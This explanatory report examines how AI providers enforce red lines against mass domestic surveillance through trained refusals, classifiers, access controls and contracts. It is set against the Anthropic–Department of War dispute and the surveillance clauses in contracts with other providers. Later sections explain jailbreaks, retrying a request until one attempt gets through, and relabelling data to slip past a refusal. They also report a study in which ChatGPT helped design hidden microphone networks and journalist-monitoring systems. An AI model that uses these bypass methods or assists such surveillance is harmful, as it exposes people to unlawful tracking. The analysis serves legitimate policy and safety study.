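# Enforcing AI Red Lines in Model Weights, Contracts and Access Controls

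## Red lines and the places where they can be enforced

A red line is a use of an AI model that the company providing it forbids, regardless of what the customer offers or intends. Anthropic, which trains and provides the Claude models, set two red lines for its military customers: no mass surveillance of Americans, and no lethal autonomous warfare, meaning the use of systems that pick a target and fire on it without a human decision. The customer in the main dispute over red lines so far is the US Department of Defense, which both sides call the Department of War in their court papers.

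Suppose an analyst in that department tries to use Claude to watch the whole American population, which the terms forbid. Claude might refuse. A program that screens the requests might block them or alert Anthropic. Anthropic might have withheld the features the job needs. Or the only barrier might be the contract, which helps only if somebody discovers the breach and is willing to act on it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), called the ban "a purely contractual limit" for the department's work. Whether it could have been more than that depends on how these systems work and who runs them.

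### Weights and deployments

A large language model is a program that continues text. It turns the words it receives into numbers, then uses billions of other numbers, called weights, in a long series of multiplications and additions to calculate a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The provider sets the weights through training, which runs the model on enormous amounts of text, and later on examples of good and bad answers, and adjusts each weight slightly to make the wanted output more likely.

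The result is a file of numbers. An engineer can't open it and find a line that forbids surveillance, because what the model tends to do or decline is spread across the numbers. Engineers change these tendencies by training the finished model further, which is called fine-tuning. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and fine-tune it. Some companies let anyone download their weights, and a model released this way is called an open-weight model.

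A deployment is a running copy of the weights together with everything around it, including the machines, the standing instructions, the databases and other tools the model can reach, the filters and the logs. The same weights can serve in many deployments at once. When a member of the public types a question into Claude's website, it goes to a service that Anthropic operates, where Anthropic can screen, store or refuse it. A government customer may instead use a copy on a closed network that a contractor or a cloud company runs. Even if the model is identical, its developer can't see how that copy is used.

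The provider also can no longer change the model quickly. The Northern District found that a deployed Claude model stays as it is and that Anthropic cannot patch it like ordinary software; someone has to install a newly trained model in its place. Whether a provider can stop a given use of Claude therefore depends on the deployment.

### Four enforcement points

According to the Northern District, the commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection: training, real-time safeguards, and a usage policy. Limits on who gets the model work differently enough from these to count as a fourth layer.

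A **trained refusal** is a model's learned disposition, stored in its weights, to decline certain requests. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit lists making biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons as tasks that Anthropic has disabled in Claude. Anthropic also trains Claude on a written constitution, a set of principles about avoiding harm and respecting things like privacy and political freedom, which is meant to guide it where no specific rule applies.

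The model can use only the conversation, the files it has opened and the results its tools return. It can't check who is asking, and it normally has no access to what the same person asked another copy yesterday. Anyone who holds the weights, including the provider, can change the refusal by training. A customer without the weights can still try a jailbreak, a prompt worded to make the model do what it was trained to refuse. When a trained refusal works, it stops the request before any harm is done. It is also part of the weights, so it goes wherever they go, including onto closed networks.

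It can also produce false refusals, which are refusals of requests that the rules permit. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention ran into refusals because it was using the general commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had to work with the government and outside partners to make the model usable for the agency's work.

**Classifiers and monitoring.** A classifier is a separate program, often a smaller model, that scores requests or answers and can flag or block them. Monitoring is the broader practice of recording use and reviewing the records, by machine or by hand. Blocking happens before the harm, but log review usually happens after it. Both cover whatever traffic passes through the point where they are installed. Monitoring has a large advantage over the model itself because it can connect many sessions from the same account over weeks. The deployment's operator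 can adjust a classifier without retraining the main model.

All this depends on someone with an interest in the red line receiving the output. Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national security customers, has a safeguard that records risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the safeguard can't intervene. A provider's safety stack is the set of technical means it uses to limit misuse, including classifiers, monitoring and trained refusals.

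**Access controls** limit who may use a model, on which machines, and with which features. The provider sets these limits, sometimes together with the company that hosts the model. They let the provider see who the customer is, how much the customer uses the model, and which functions the customer uses, but the provider knows only what the customer has declared about the purpose. Access controls act before harm occurs, but they block good uses along with bad ones.

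According to the Northern District, Anthropic used this lever in April 2026, when it released a new model called Mythos only for defending computer systems against attack, under the name Project Glasswing. It briefed senior officials before releasing the model outside the company and extended access to government partners only later. But a provider that has handed over a copy it can't reach has mostly lost this lever, at least until the customer wants a newer model.

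**Contracts and licences.** A usage policy lists the forbidden uses that a customer accepts by contract. For an open-weight model, a licence can similarly bind anyone who downloads the file. A contract can forbid an aim in plain words, even one that no single request would reveal, which technical methods can't easily do. But a contract doesn't detect breaches, so the provider has to learn of them from an audit, a leak or the newspapers. The provider can then end the contract or sue, for example, but mostly after the harm is done. The threat of these consequences may still deter some customers.

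Neither party can rewrite a contract alone, but a large customer can demand new terms as a condition of doing business. The government prefers to replace a provider's list of red lines with an "any lawful use" clause, which leaves the law as the only written limit on how it uses the model.

### The records example

A small data project shows how a red line looks different from each of these four positions. An analyst at a government agency has bought a table of phone locations from a data broker, a company that collects and sells personal data. Each row holds a device number, a time and a place. Over about a week, the analyst asks a model for help with six steps. Someone at a delivery firm or a supermarket chain could ask for help with any of them.

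Here are two projects that the six steps could serve.

| Step | Narrow version | Population-wide version |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Clean the purchased location table | Phones seen at one port during 90 days | Every phone the broker covers, nationwide |
| 2. Match it to a second dataset | A list of 40 theft suspects named in a court order; the analyst deletes all other rows | A commercial file with the names and addresses of nearly all adults |
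| 3. Write a scoring function | Counts the nights a suspect was at the port when cargo vanished | Counts visits to demonstrations, places of worship and lawyers' offices |
| 4. Summarise one person's file | One suspect, for the detective on the case | One resident, as a pattern for all the others |
| 5. Rank all the files | 40 files | Some 260 million files |
| 6. Run the whole every night | Until the court order expires | With no end date |

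The narrow version is assumed here to be lawful. Whether the population-wide version would break any law is harder to determine than it looks, because the agency bought the data on the open market. But it is plainly the kind of activity that a ban on mass surveillance is meant to cover.

The two versions differ in their aggregate purpose, meaning what the tasks achieve together, which may not show in any single task. The same code removes duplicate rows for one port or a whole country, and the same routine ranks 40 files or 260 million. The purpose is most likely to show at step 3, because somebody has to tell the model what to count, but an analyst who would rather not explain can label the column "site type 4" instead of "demonstrations". Most of the steps also produce ordinary software that runs without the model. If the model refuses step 6, the analyst already has the other five and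 can schedule a nightly job by hand.

A trained refusal can depend only on what the analyst pastes into one session. Monitoring could link all six requests if they come from one account and the provider can read the traffic. Access controls would show the provider only that a known agency is using features it has paid for. A contract could explicitly forbid the population-wide version, but the provider might not learn of a breach for years, if ever.

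### The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of Defense

US intelligence and defence agencies had been using Claude since November 2024 through a partnership with the data company Palantir, according to a March 2026 court ruling (*anthropic vs dow preliminary injunction ruling*). In July 2025 the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms for military work were looser than those for the public. By January 2026 they allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some kinds of intelligence collection, but they had never allowed mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

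In the autumn of 2025 the two sides began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a department AI platform. The department told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and accept a clause covering "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but refused to drop the two red lines. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, made the demand general policy in a memorandum requiring an "any lawful use" term in every department contract for AI services.

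Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, negotiated by email. On weapons, Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough and that a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, Anthropic worried that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. It also argued more broadly that AI changes what surveillance can do "in ways that existing law was not written to address". A promise to stay within the law does not answer that argument, which is probably why the parties exchanged drafts for three months without reaching agreement. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if it preferred one.

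On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei in person. According to the account that the Northern District treated as undisputed, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that the department had other vendors, who would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree to all lawful uses. Otherwise, the department would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without the restrictions.

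Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the department the access it wanted. The next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave those that depended on it six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the break, according to a press report that the court quotes.

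The formal designation is dated 3 March, and Anthropic received the letter on 4 March. The label marks a supplier as a possible channel for sabotage or interference and lets the department exclude it from sensitive systems. The government typically reserves it for companies from countries that the US views as adversaries, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026). As of September 2026, no other American company had received it, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, an entry in a public database of court cases. Talks had not quite stopped by the morning of 4 March, when Michael wrote to Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on the latest draft contract.

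Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March. Parloff, who followed the case for the legal publication Lawfare, explained that it needed two because Hegseth had made two designations at about the same time under different statutes.

In Anthropic's California suit, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures with a preliminary injunction on 26 March. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, set aside one designation and barred the government from carrying out the directives of 27 February. The government had appealed against the March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, which put the appeal on hold until the Washington case was decided. The appeal was still open in October.

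Anthropic challenged the designation under the other statute directly in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears such cases. On 8 April the court declined to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The department reaffirmed its decision on 3 June, and Anthropic filed a second petition to protect its position, as Foretek reported in *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (2026). On 25 September the court ruled two to one for the department, as Reuters reported in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

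On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree. Morse based the forecast on three major cases since 2018 in which the same court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Until the full court acts, the designation that the three judges upheld remains in force. Under that statute, the department can refuse to contract with Anthropic and bar its contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor on department work.

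## What counts as mass domestic surveillance

Anthropic and the department argued for months over the phrase "domestic mass surveillance." The blogger thezvi points out in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that it isn't a standard term in American law. The public hasn't seen a definition in any of the contracts.

Every way of enforcing a red line on mass domestic surveillance needs a definition of the term. To train a model to refuse, engineers collect example requests and decide whether the model should help with each one. Building a classifier requires the same decisions, plus a score above which it blocks a request. A judge needs contract language that applies to situations the parties didn't foresee when they signed. If the engineers think that searching a purchased database is surveillance and the Pentagon's lawyers think it isn't, the model will refuse work that the Pentagon believes the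 contract allows. In Scientific American's *How Anthropic’s safety-first ethos collided with the Pentagon*, Emelia Probasco, a senior fellow at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, says that "whole armies of lawyers" are working out how to interpret "illegal surveillance of Americans", a phrase that seems easier to define than "mass domestic surveillance".

### Mass, domestic, surveillance

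"Mass" excludes surveillance of particular people for particular reasons. To get a warrant, police generally have to show a judge probable cause, meaning good grounds to expect evidence of a crime, and describe what they will search. Monitoring forty theft suspects named in a court order is not mass surveillance. It's hard to say how many people make a mass, and a number may be the wrong test. How the watchers chose the people seems to matter more. An investigation of a large fraud ring might have 3,000 real suspects, while a programme that profiles all 3,000 residents of a small town includes people whom nobody suspects of anything.

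"Domestic" excludes foreign intelligence, which Anthropic says it supports. The word can refer to where people are or to their nationality. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), which governs surveillance of communications for foreign intelligence, protects "U.S. persons", mainly citizens and permanent residents. Someone living in Ohio on a temporary visa is not a U.S. person, and probably isn't one of the "Americans" in Anthropic's contract either. Foreign surveillance can also include Americans' messages, because one section of FISA lets the government collect the messages of foreigners abroad without a warrant, including any that Americans sent them.

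"Surveillance" is the most problematic term. In ordinary speech it covers both gathering information about people and looking through it. According to Laperruque (2026), in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal With the Department of Defense*, the US government has long used the word for the gathering alone. Under that definition, an officer who searches an existing database for a named American isn't conducting surveillance. Language models mostly work on data that others have already collected, so the red line would cover almost nothing a model could do.

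Mass domestic surveillance could be defined, in a way that fits Anthropic's objection, as collecting or analysing information about many people in the United States, or Americans anywhere, to learn what they do as individuals, without grounds to suspect each of them. This definition covers purchased and public data but excludes searches under a warrant, foreign intelligence work that discards Americans' records, and aggregate statistics, such as the number of passengers on a bus route. None of the published clauses is this explicit.

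### The wording in the contracts

Anthropic's contract barred "mass surveillance of Americans", according to The Washington Times's (2026) report on the August ruling. The phrase has no exception for lawful or unintended surveillance. It still allows warrantless surveillance of a few dozen activists, because that isn't "mass" surveillance, and profiling of every foreign student in the country, because they aren't "Americans".

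The phrase also doesn't mention purchased data. Axios' *OpenAI-Pentagon deal faces same safety concerns that plagued Anthropic talks* reports that Anthropic asked for an explicit ban on bulk collection of Americans' public information, including location, browsing and financial data from brokers, and that the department refused. Thezvi, who draws partly on private sources, adds that Anthropic offered late in the talks to allow work under FISA if it didn't have to support analysis of such bulk data. The department reportedly compromised on other wording but insisted on that analysis. If this is right, the surveillance dispute had by then narrowed to data that the government can buy.

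OpenAI accepted the phrase "all lawful purposes" and added limits. It published the first version of those limits on 28 February in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which stated that the system "shall not be used for unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information". This wording does not prohibit monitoring that is constrained, that covers people who are not U.S. persons, or that uses information that is not private.

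- "Unconstrained" lets through a nationwide programme with some constraint on it, perhaps a supervisor's signature and a rule to delete the data after five years. The EFF, a digital rights group, asked what the word means "and according to whom".
- "Private information" lets through location records that any company could buy.
- The clause ends with "as consistent with these authorities", which refers to the Fourth Amendment (the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches), FISA, a presidential order on intelligence work called Executive Order 12333, and other rules. It arguably lets through whatever they allow. Laperruque recalls that the government collected Americans' phone records in bulk for a decade under a provision of FISA.

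OpenAI replied that the department considers mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans for it. A spokesperson told Axios that the military can use public information only for authorised national security missions. That restricts the purpose of surveillance but not how many people the military can look at. OpenAI also wrote that its contract refers to the laws as they stand today, so a later change wouldn't loosen the limits. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* doubts that contract law works this way, and Lawfare notes that such limits leave interpretation to the Pentagon.

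After protests from users and employees, OpenAI announced new language on 2 March. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the original deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Under the new language, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S ...". It adds that the department understands this to rule out "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including by buying or using "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information".

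The new ban is better because it drops the words "mass", "unconstrained" and "private", so it could protect even a single American, and because it names purchased data. The legal researcher Charlie Bullock, whom thezvi quotes, called it a significant improvement on the surveillance issue but cautioned that nobody can be sure without the full contract. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, wrote that a ban on using commercial datasets for intelligence would go beyond current law.

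Carson then imagined being an "evil" general counsel who wants to get around the text. The counsel would argue that "surveillance" has its FISA meaning, roughly the interception of communications with a device, so analysing purchased data doesn't count. The counsel would also argue that "tracking" requires a target and some persistence, so it would not cover a single question about who was near a certain street in Tulsa on 2 March, and that "monitoring" requires persistence too. Finally, the counsel would point out that the second sentence reports what "the Department understands" instead of stating a prohibition. When asked whether the government would really read the clause this way, Carson answered "Maybe."

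The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" allow the collection of Americans' data as a by-product, even when everyone involved expects it. Laperruque cites US Special Operations Command's purchase of location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If 1% of them were Americans, the military got the movements of 980,000 Americans, arguably without deliberately tracking any of them. A former Pentagon official told The Intercept (2026) that the word "intentional" is a "get out of jail free card". The phrase "personal or identifiable" might not cover a table of device numbers without names, although a phone's overnight location often identifies its owner.

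OpenAI also said the department had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use the service without a new agreement. Carson doubts that this provision is in the contract. Laperruque asks what would stop an intelligence agency from having another office of the department use the service on its behalf, even if the provision is there.

Google's terms are known only from press reports. Reuters, citing The Information, reported on 28 April that Google's agreement for classified work describes its system as "not intended for, and should not be used for, domestic mass surveillance". The same sentence then mentions autonomous weapons and ends with "without appropriate human oversight and control". That condition may apply only to weapons. If it also applies to surveillance, the agreement would allow a programme that profiles the whole population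 as long as an officer supervises it. "Should not" is also weaker than the "shall not" in OpenAI's clause. The agreement requires Google to help adjust its safety filters at the government's request and, according to Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers*, "does not confer any right to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making". Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, called the language "aspirational", according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

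### Buying what would otherwise need a warrant

Most of these gaps would matter little if the law forbade mass surveillance. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, in which Anthropic refused the department's demand, Amodei (2026) argued that it doesn't. The government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can assemble this "scattered, individually innocuous data" into a full picture of anyone's life.

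American courts have struggled with the same idea, known as the mosaic theory. *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (Kerr, 2012) contrasts it with the traditional approach, in which a court considers each step the police took separately and finds a search only if one of those steps was a search. Under the mosaic theory, steps that are not searches individually can add up to one. In 2010 the D.C. Circuit applied the theory to police who had tracked a car by GPS for 28 days. Anyone may watch a car on a public road, but four weeks of its movements show much more about the driver than any one trip. When the case reached the Supreme Court in 2012 as *United States v. Jones*, five justices supported some form of the theory in separate opinions, although the majority opinion decided the case on other grounds.

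In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the government conducts a search when it obtains seven days of a phone's location records from the phone company. Until then the government could rely on the third-party doctrine, under which people lose their constitutional protection for information they hand to a business, such as a bank. The Court refused to extend the doctrine to phone location records because they are so revealing and people can hardly avoid producing them. It left open whether obtaining fewer than seven days of records would count as a search. *The Mosaic Theory's Two Steps*, an article in the Texas Law Review, describes the confusion that followed about the mosaic theory's place in the law.

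Kerr had argued that courts should reject the theory because they would have to decide how long the surveillance must last, which methods count, and whether to combine what different officers learned in different investigations. He expected the technology to change before courts answered these questions. He also worried that the theory would discourage legislators from writing clearer privacy laws, and recommended that judges instead treat certain steps as searches in every case.

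The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) comes close to that recommendation for phone location. Police investigating a robbery had obtained Google location records for phones near the scene, covering two hours for some of them. The government argued that two hours was too short to be a search. The Court disagreed, partly because any time limit would raise unanswerable questions, such as whether, if six hours did not count as a search, an officer could request 6 a.m. to noon and then start again at 12:30. Kerr called the result "an expansive pro-privacy opinion" in Stanford Law School's *Stanford's Orin Kerr on Court's Decision Requiring Warrant for Google Location Data*.

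But in both cases the government had compelled a company to hand over data. Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* notes that *Chatrie* doesn't settle whether the government can buy similar information on the open market. Laperruque wrote in March that the executive branch had never published its legal reasoning for such purchases and that no independent court had ruled on them. After the decision, Don Bell of The Constitution Project told CyberScoop that Congress needs to ban these purchases. For now, an agency may be able to buy months of everybody's location data without conducting a search, even though a detective conducts one by demanding two hours of a single suspect's data from Google. A contract that permits "any lawful use" leaves the same gap.

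An AI company faces the same difficulties Kerr describes. If the harm lies in the combination, somebody has to decide which requests to combine, over what period and from which users. A court can postpone those decisions for years, but an engineer building a monitoring system has to set exact limits.

### What happens when analysis gets cheap

Amodei's argument depends on the claim that data revealing a great deal about millions of people already exists, and that most of them have been protected because nobody could pay enough analysts to go through it. The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (September 2026).

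One test used 200 sets of invented social media posts about two fictional protest movements. The models had to work out which accounts belonged to the same person and which people would interest an investigator. A typical set was about 37,000 words. Anthropic estimates a human analyst would need about two and a half hours just to read it, while the model Claude Mythos Preview produced a complete assessment in about 11 minutes.

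Suppose each of the 260 million files in the population-wide records project were that long. Reading them all once would take analysts 650 million hours, or a year's work for about 325,000 people. At 11 minutes a file, about 5,400 copies of the model running day and night would finish in a year. This is a rough calculation, because each test set mixed several people's accounts and a location file looks quite different. But it shows how the model could bring a project that no agency could staff within an agency's budget.

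Another test used real posts by 1,697 people whose home locations the researchers already knew. At least one of six models reliably placed 135 of them, or 8%, within a kilometre of home using one week of posts. Most of the 135 had mentioned a street, a venue or a campus building. For 17, the only clues were things like slang, local sports teams and bus lines, and Anthropic attributes another 23 of the matches to luck.

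The result calls for caution because the invented posts were repetitive and not fully realistic, the two and a half hours are an estimate of reading time and not a timed test of an analyst, and Anthropic did not measure how much more a real agency would achieve with the model than without it. Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusion. Nor does the model's speed show that it is accurate. A system that wrongly flagged only 1% of 260 million people would put 2.6 million under suspicion, and checking them would again require human analysts. Still, it is hard to dismiss the finding that a model gets through this material many times faster than a person can read it, and the law on purchased data took shape when reading was expensive.

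### Testing the wording

The narrow version of the records example covers about 40 suspects at one port, and the broad version scores nearly every adult in the country. Two borderline cases make the test harder. The first is the prayer app data, bought to find targets abroad but containing data on perhaps a million Americans. In the second, adapted from a scenario of Laperruque's, the military uses purchased location data to look for smuggling routes across parts of the border that the government has designated National Defense Areas. Most of the phones belong to people who live or work there.

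| Clause | Narrow version | Population-wide version | Prayer app | Border area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's contract | Allows it | Forbids it | Unclear, since the targets are foreign | Probably forbids it |
| OpenAI, 28 February | Allows it if the military may help the police | Probably allows it, since the data is on sale | Allows it | Probably allows it |
| OpenAI, 2 March | Forbids it if read literally | Forbids it in ordinary English, but perhaps not in FISA's terms | Probably allows it, since the Americans are a by-product | Depends on what "deliberate" means |
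| Google, as reported | Allows it | Forbids it, unless human oversight is enough | Unclear | Unclear |

In the first column, OpenAI's March wording, the strictest on paper, seems to rule out even the harmless project, because the analyst deliberately tracks 40 Americans with commercially acquired data. One could allow the project by reading the clause's opening phrase, "Consistent with applicable laws", as permission for whatever the law permits. But the same reading would also allow the population-wide version, at least until a court or Congress says that buying the data is illegal. The clause doesn't address the actual difference between the two projects, which is that only in the first is there a reason to look at each person.

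The prayer app also shows a limit of the definition given earlier, because whether the work counts as mass surveillance depends on a filtering step that may happen before the model receives any data. If software removes the Americans' records before anyone analyses them, the work is foreign intelligence. If the records stay in and the model profiles everyone, the work is mass surveillance of Americans, whatever the buyer intended. The border case depends on what the analyst asks for. A count of crossings by hour and place is a statistic, but a list of the phones that cross most often is a set of individual profiles.

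### The Pentagon's grey area

In February a senior official complained to Axios that there was "considerable gray area" around Anthropic's restrictions and that the Pentagon couldn't be expected to negotiate individual uses with a company. Peter Asaro, co-founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, told Scientific American that, on a generous reading, surveillance has become impossible to define in the age of AI. He also gave a pessimistic reading, in which officials want to use the models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons but don't want to say so, and therefore "call it a gray area".

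The generous reading has some merit. The prayer app and the border are hard cases even for people acting in good faith, and an officer with a deadline can't wait for a company's lawyers. Asaro's definition doesn't help much, because it counts almost any mass data collection given to an AI as mass surveillance. It would cover a study of traffic jams, and even the first step of the port investigation, in which the analyst cleans up 90 days of records for every phone in the area.

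Anthropic proposed clarifying the vague restriction by banning bulk analysis of Americans' purchased data. This would have settled the population-wide version and most of the border case without negotiating over individual missions. The department refused. It may have wanted the data for counterintelligence, or objected to any company setting limits on lawful work, so the refusal doesn't prove that it had a surveillance programme in mind. Emil Michael, its negotiator, said publicly that it does not engage in unlawful domestic surveillance, but the dispute was over lawful surveillance.

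## Refusals trained into the model and how they hold against prompting

A ban on mass domestic surveillance has no effect on a model until engineers turn it into training examples of good and bad answers. The model then has to apply whatever it learned from them to requests nobody anticipated.

### From a written rule to the weights

Providers differ in the details and keep many of them secret, but training a refusal usually takes four steps.

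The provider first writes down how the model should behave. Anthropic calls its document a constitution, and OpenAI calls its own the Model Spec. A rule in such a document can be a flat ban or a list of factors to weigh. In the records example, the provider might instruct the model to help with the port investigation, decline the population-wide version, and ask the analyst about the scope if the request leaves it unclear.

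Next, staff or another model working from the document write example conversations, which pair requests with the answers the model should give. The training program goes through each answer one piece of text at a time, takes the probability p that the model gave to the right piece, and counts −log p as the error. The error is 3.9 if the model gave the right piece a 2% chance, and 0.05 if it gave it a 95% chance. The program then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error.

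After that, most providers add preference training. The model writes several answers to one request, and people or another model pick the better one. Engineers use thousands of these choices to train a reward model, a separate program that gives every answer a score r. The usual formula connecting scores to choices is:

probability that a judge prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

An answer that scores two points higher should therefore win about 88% of comparisons. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the main model to produce high-scoring answers more often, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting version. The judges have to reward helping with the port investigation as well as refusing the population-wide version. If they reward only refusals, the model may start refusing anything that involves location data.

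Finally, testers try requests that weren't in the model's training data, including jailbreaks. They count how often it wrongly helps and how often it wrongly refuses, and engineers turn those failures into new training examples.

Even a good test result doesn't show what the model has learned. If most of the forbidden examples mention dissidents or demonstrations, the model may have learned to react to those words rather than to the purpose of the request. An analyst who labels a data column "site type 4" instead of "demonstrations" would then get help with the same project.

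### Surveillance in the constitution and the Model Spec

The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 contains a short list of hard constraints, things Claude should never do whatever the instructions or arguments. They include helping to make weapons capable of mass casualties and helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate power. Mass surveillance isn't on the list. Claude should weigh privacy and freedom from undue surveillance against other values, such as the rule of law and access to information, so it has to judge which surveillance is "undue". Anthropic bases the constraint on seizing power partly on the idea that such attempts have always needed many people's cooperation. That constraint could cover surveillance in a coup, but it would rarely cover a programme that an elected government runs within the law.

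Anthropic wrote the constitution for its general-access models and noted that some specialised models don't fully fit it. The constitution therefore doesn't settle how Claude Gov should treat surveillance, which is consistent with the Northern District's finding that only the contract banned surveillance in the department's work.

OpenAI's wording sounds stricter. The "red-line principles" near the start of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) include a commitment that nobody should ever use its models to facilitate severe harms, including mass surveillance. The principles apply "across all deployments", with no exception for governments. OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values on 29 October 2026 (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Mowshowitz (2026), who writes the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, compared the new text with an earlier one in *OpenAI Updates Its Model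 Spec* and reported that the red-line principles hadn't changed.

But a commitment about how people use a model is different from an instruction to the model. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the Spec also contains public commitments about training and deployment that go beyond measurable behaviour, and uses an example from the red-line principles. The red line on mass surveillance may be mainly a promise about what OpenAI will do, and it gives GPT no guidance on how to recognise mass surveillance in a request.

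The rules that GPT should apply directly have levels of authority, and neither users nor developers can override the highest, called root. Mowshowitz reports that the October version puts more emphasis on using root rules against "exposing private personal information or violating applicable laws". Both prohibitions leave the same gap for purchased data as the contracts do.

OpenAI also has a principled reason for keeping such rules few. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the company calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation of its approach. OpenAI argued that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This worry is reasonable, but it pushes unclear cases towards compliance. For example, an analyst who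 asks for a scoring function has a clear intention, and no firm rule obviously forbids the request.

It's also uncertain how much of this applies on a government network. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the Spec describes GPT models in ChatGPT and the API. In its principles for national security partnerships, OpenAI promises not to support using its tools for mass domestic surveillance, but that is a policy about customers, and a model on a classified network may or may not follow it. Even in ordinary products, OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026).

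Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Claude's constitution, and thinks the October revision may have widened the gap. The difference matters less for surveillance than one might expect, because under either approach the model must judge whether a request counts as surveillance.

### How wording changes a refusal

A trained refusal suits a closed government network better than almost any other safeguard because it is part of the model's weights and acts before harm occurs. It works without giving the provider logs, on-site staff or access to the customer's data. Every copy of the model includes it, so a customer running thousands of copies doesn't need a monitor for each one.

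Training makes a model likely to refuse a request but doesn't guarantee it. The model calculates probabilities from the text it is given, so requests with the same aim but different wording can get different answers, and so can identical requests. If a model refuses a request 99% of the time and each attempt is independent, someone who submits it 100 times in separate sessions has a 63% chance of getting at least one answer.

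Hussain's *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) is the most detailed study of refusals of surveillance requests, and it also reviews why jailbreaks work. One explanation is that training to be helpful conflicts with training to refuse, and some prompts make the model favour helping. Another is that safety training doesn't generalise to everything the model can do. Researchers have built automated attacks that succeeded more than 90% of the time against models such as ChatGPT and Llama 2, an older open-weight model, and others found that stronger models can be easier to persuade than weaker ones. But providers do fix known weaknesses. When Hussain tried widely shared jailbreaks on ChatGPT in an early round of tests in 2026, it often refused.

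### 110 surveillance requests to ChatGPT

Hussain wrote 110 prompts, partly with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and tested the final set on ChatGPT's public website in May 2026. Hussain entered each prompt in a new, logged-out session, using the model that first-time visitors get. Of the prompts, 55 were plain-language requests and the other 55 were jailbreaks that covered different scenarios.

Hussain then read every answer and recorded whether it gave substantive help, whether it mentioned a legal or ethical concern, and whether it suggested a lawful or more private alternative. A fourth label marked refusals that still supplied something harmful, such as code or a design.

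ChatGPT gave substantive help for 33 of the 55 plain requests (60%) and 40 of the 55 jailbreaks (73%). Hussain retried the 22 unsuccessful plain requests with a fixed jailbreak text in front, and ChatGPT helped with 8 of them. Of the 40 jailbreak answers that helped, 35 contained no legal or ethical concern and no alternative. The table combines the plain requests and the jailbreaks but excludes the retries.

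| Category | Answers with substantive help |
|---|---|
| Cameras, sensors and other infrastructure | 12 of 15 |
| Profiling or locating individuals | 12 of 17 |
| Writing surveillance code | 11 of 17 |
| Inferring health, politics and other sensitive traits | 11 of 16 |
| Automated surveillance workflows | 8 of 15 |
| Disinformation and censorship | 8 of 18 |
| Systems that combine several of these | 11 of 12 |

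Some of the plain requests could have come from a city engineer or a fleet manager, but others are harder to excuse. ChatGPT explained how to hide a network of microphones in an apartment, and it designed a system that monitors journalists and activists on social media and recommends a follow-up for each. It also described how to combine licence plate readings from across a metropolitan area into a record of each car's routes and regular stops, which is close to the population-wide records project but with cars instead of phones.

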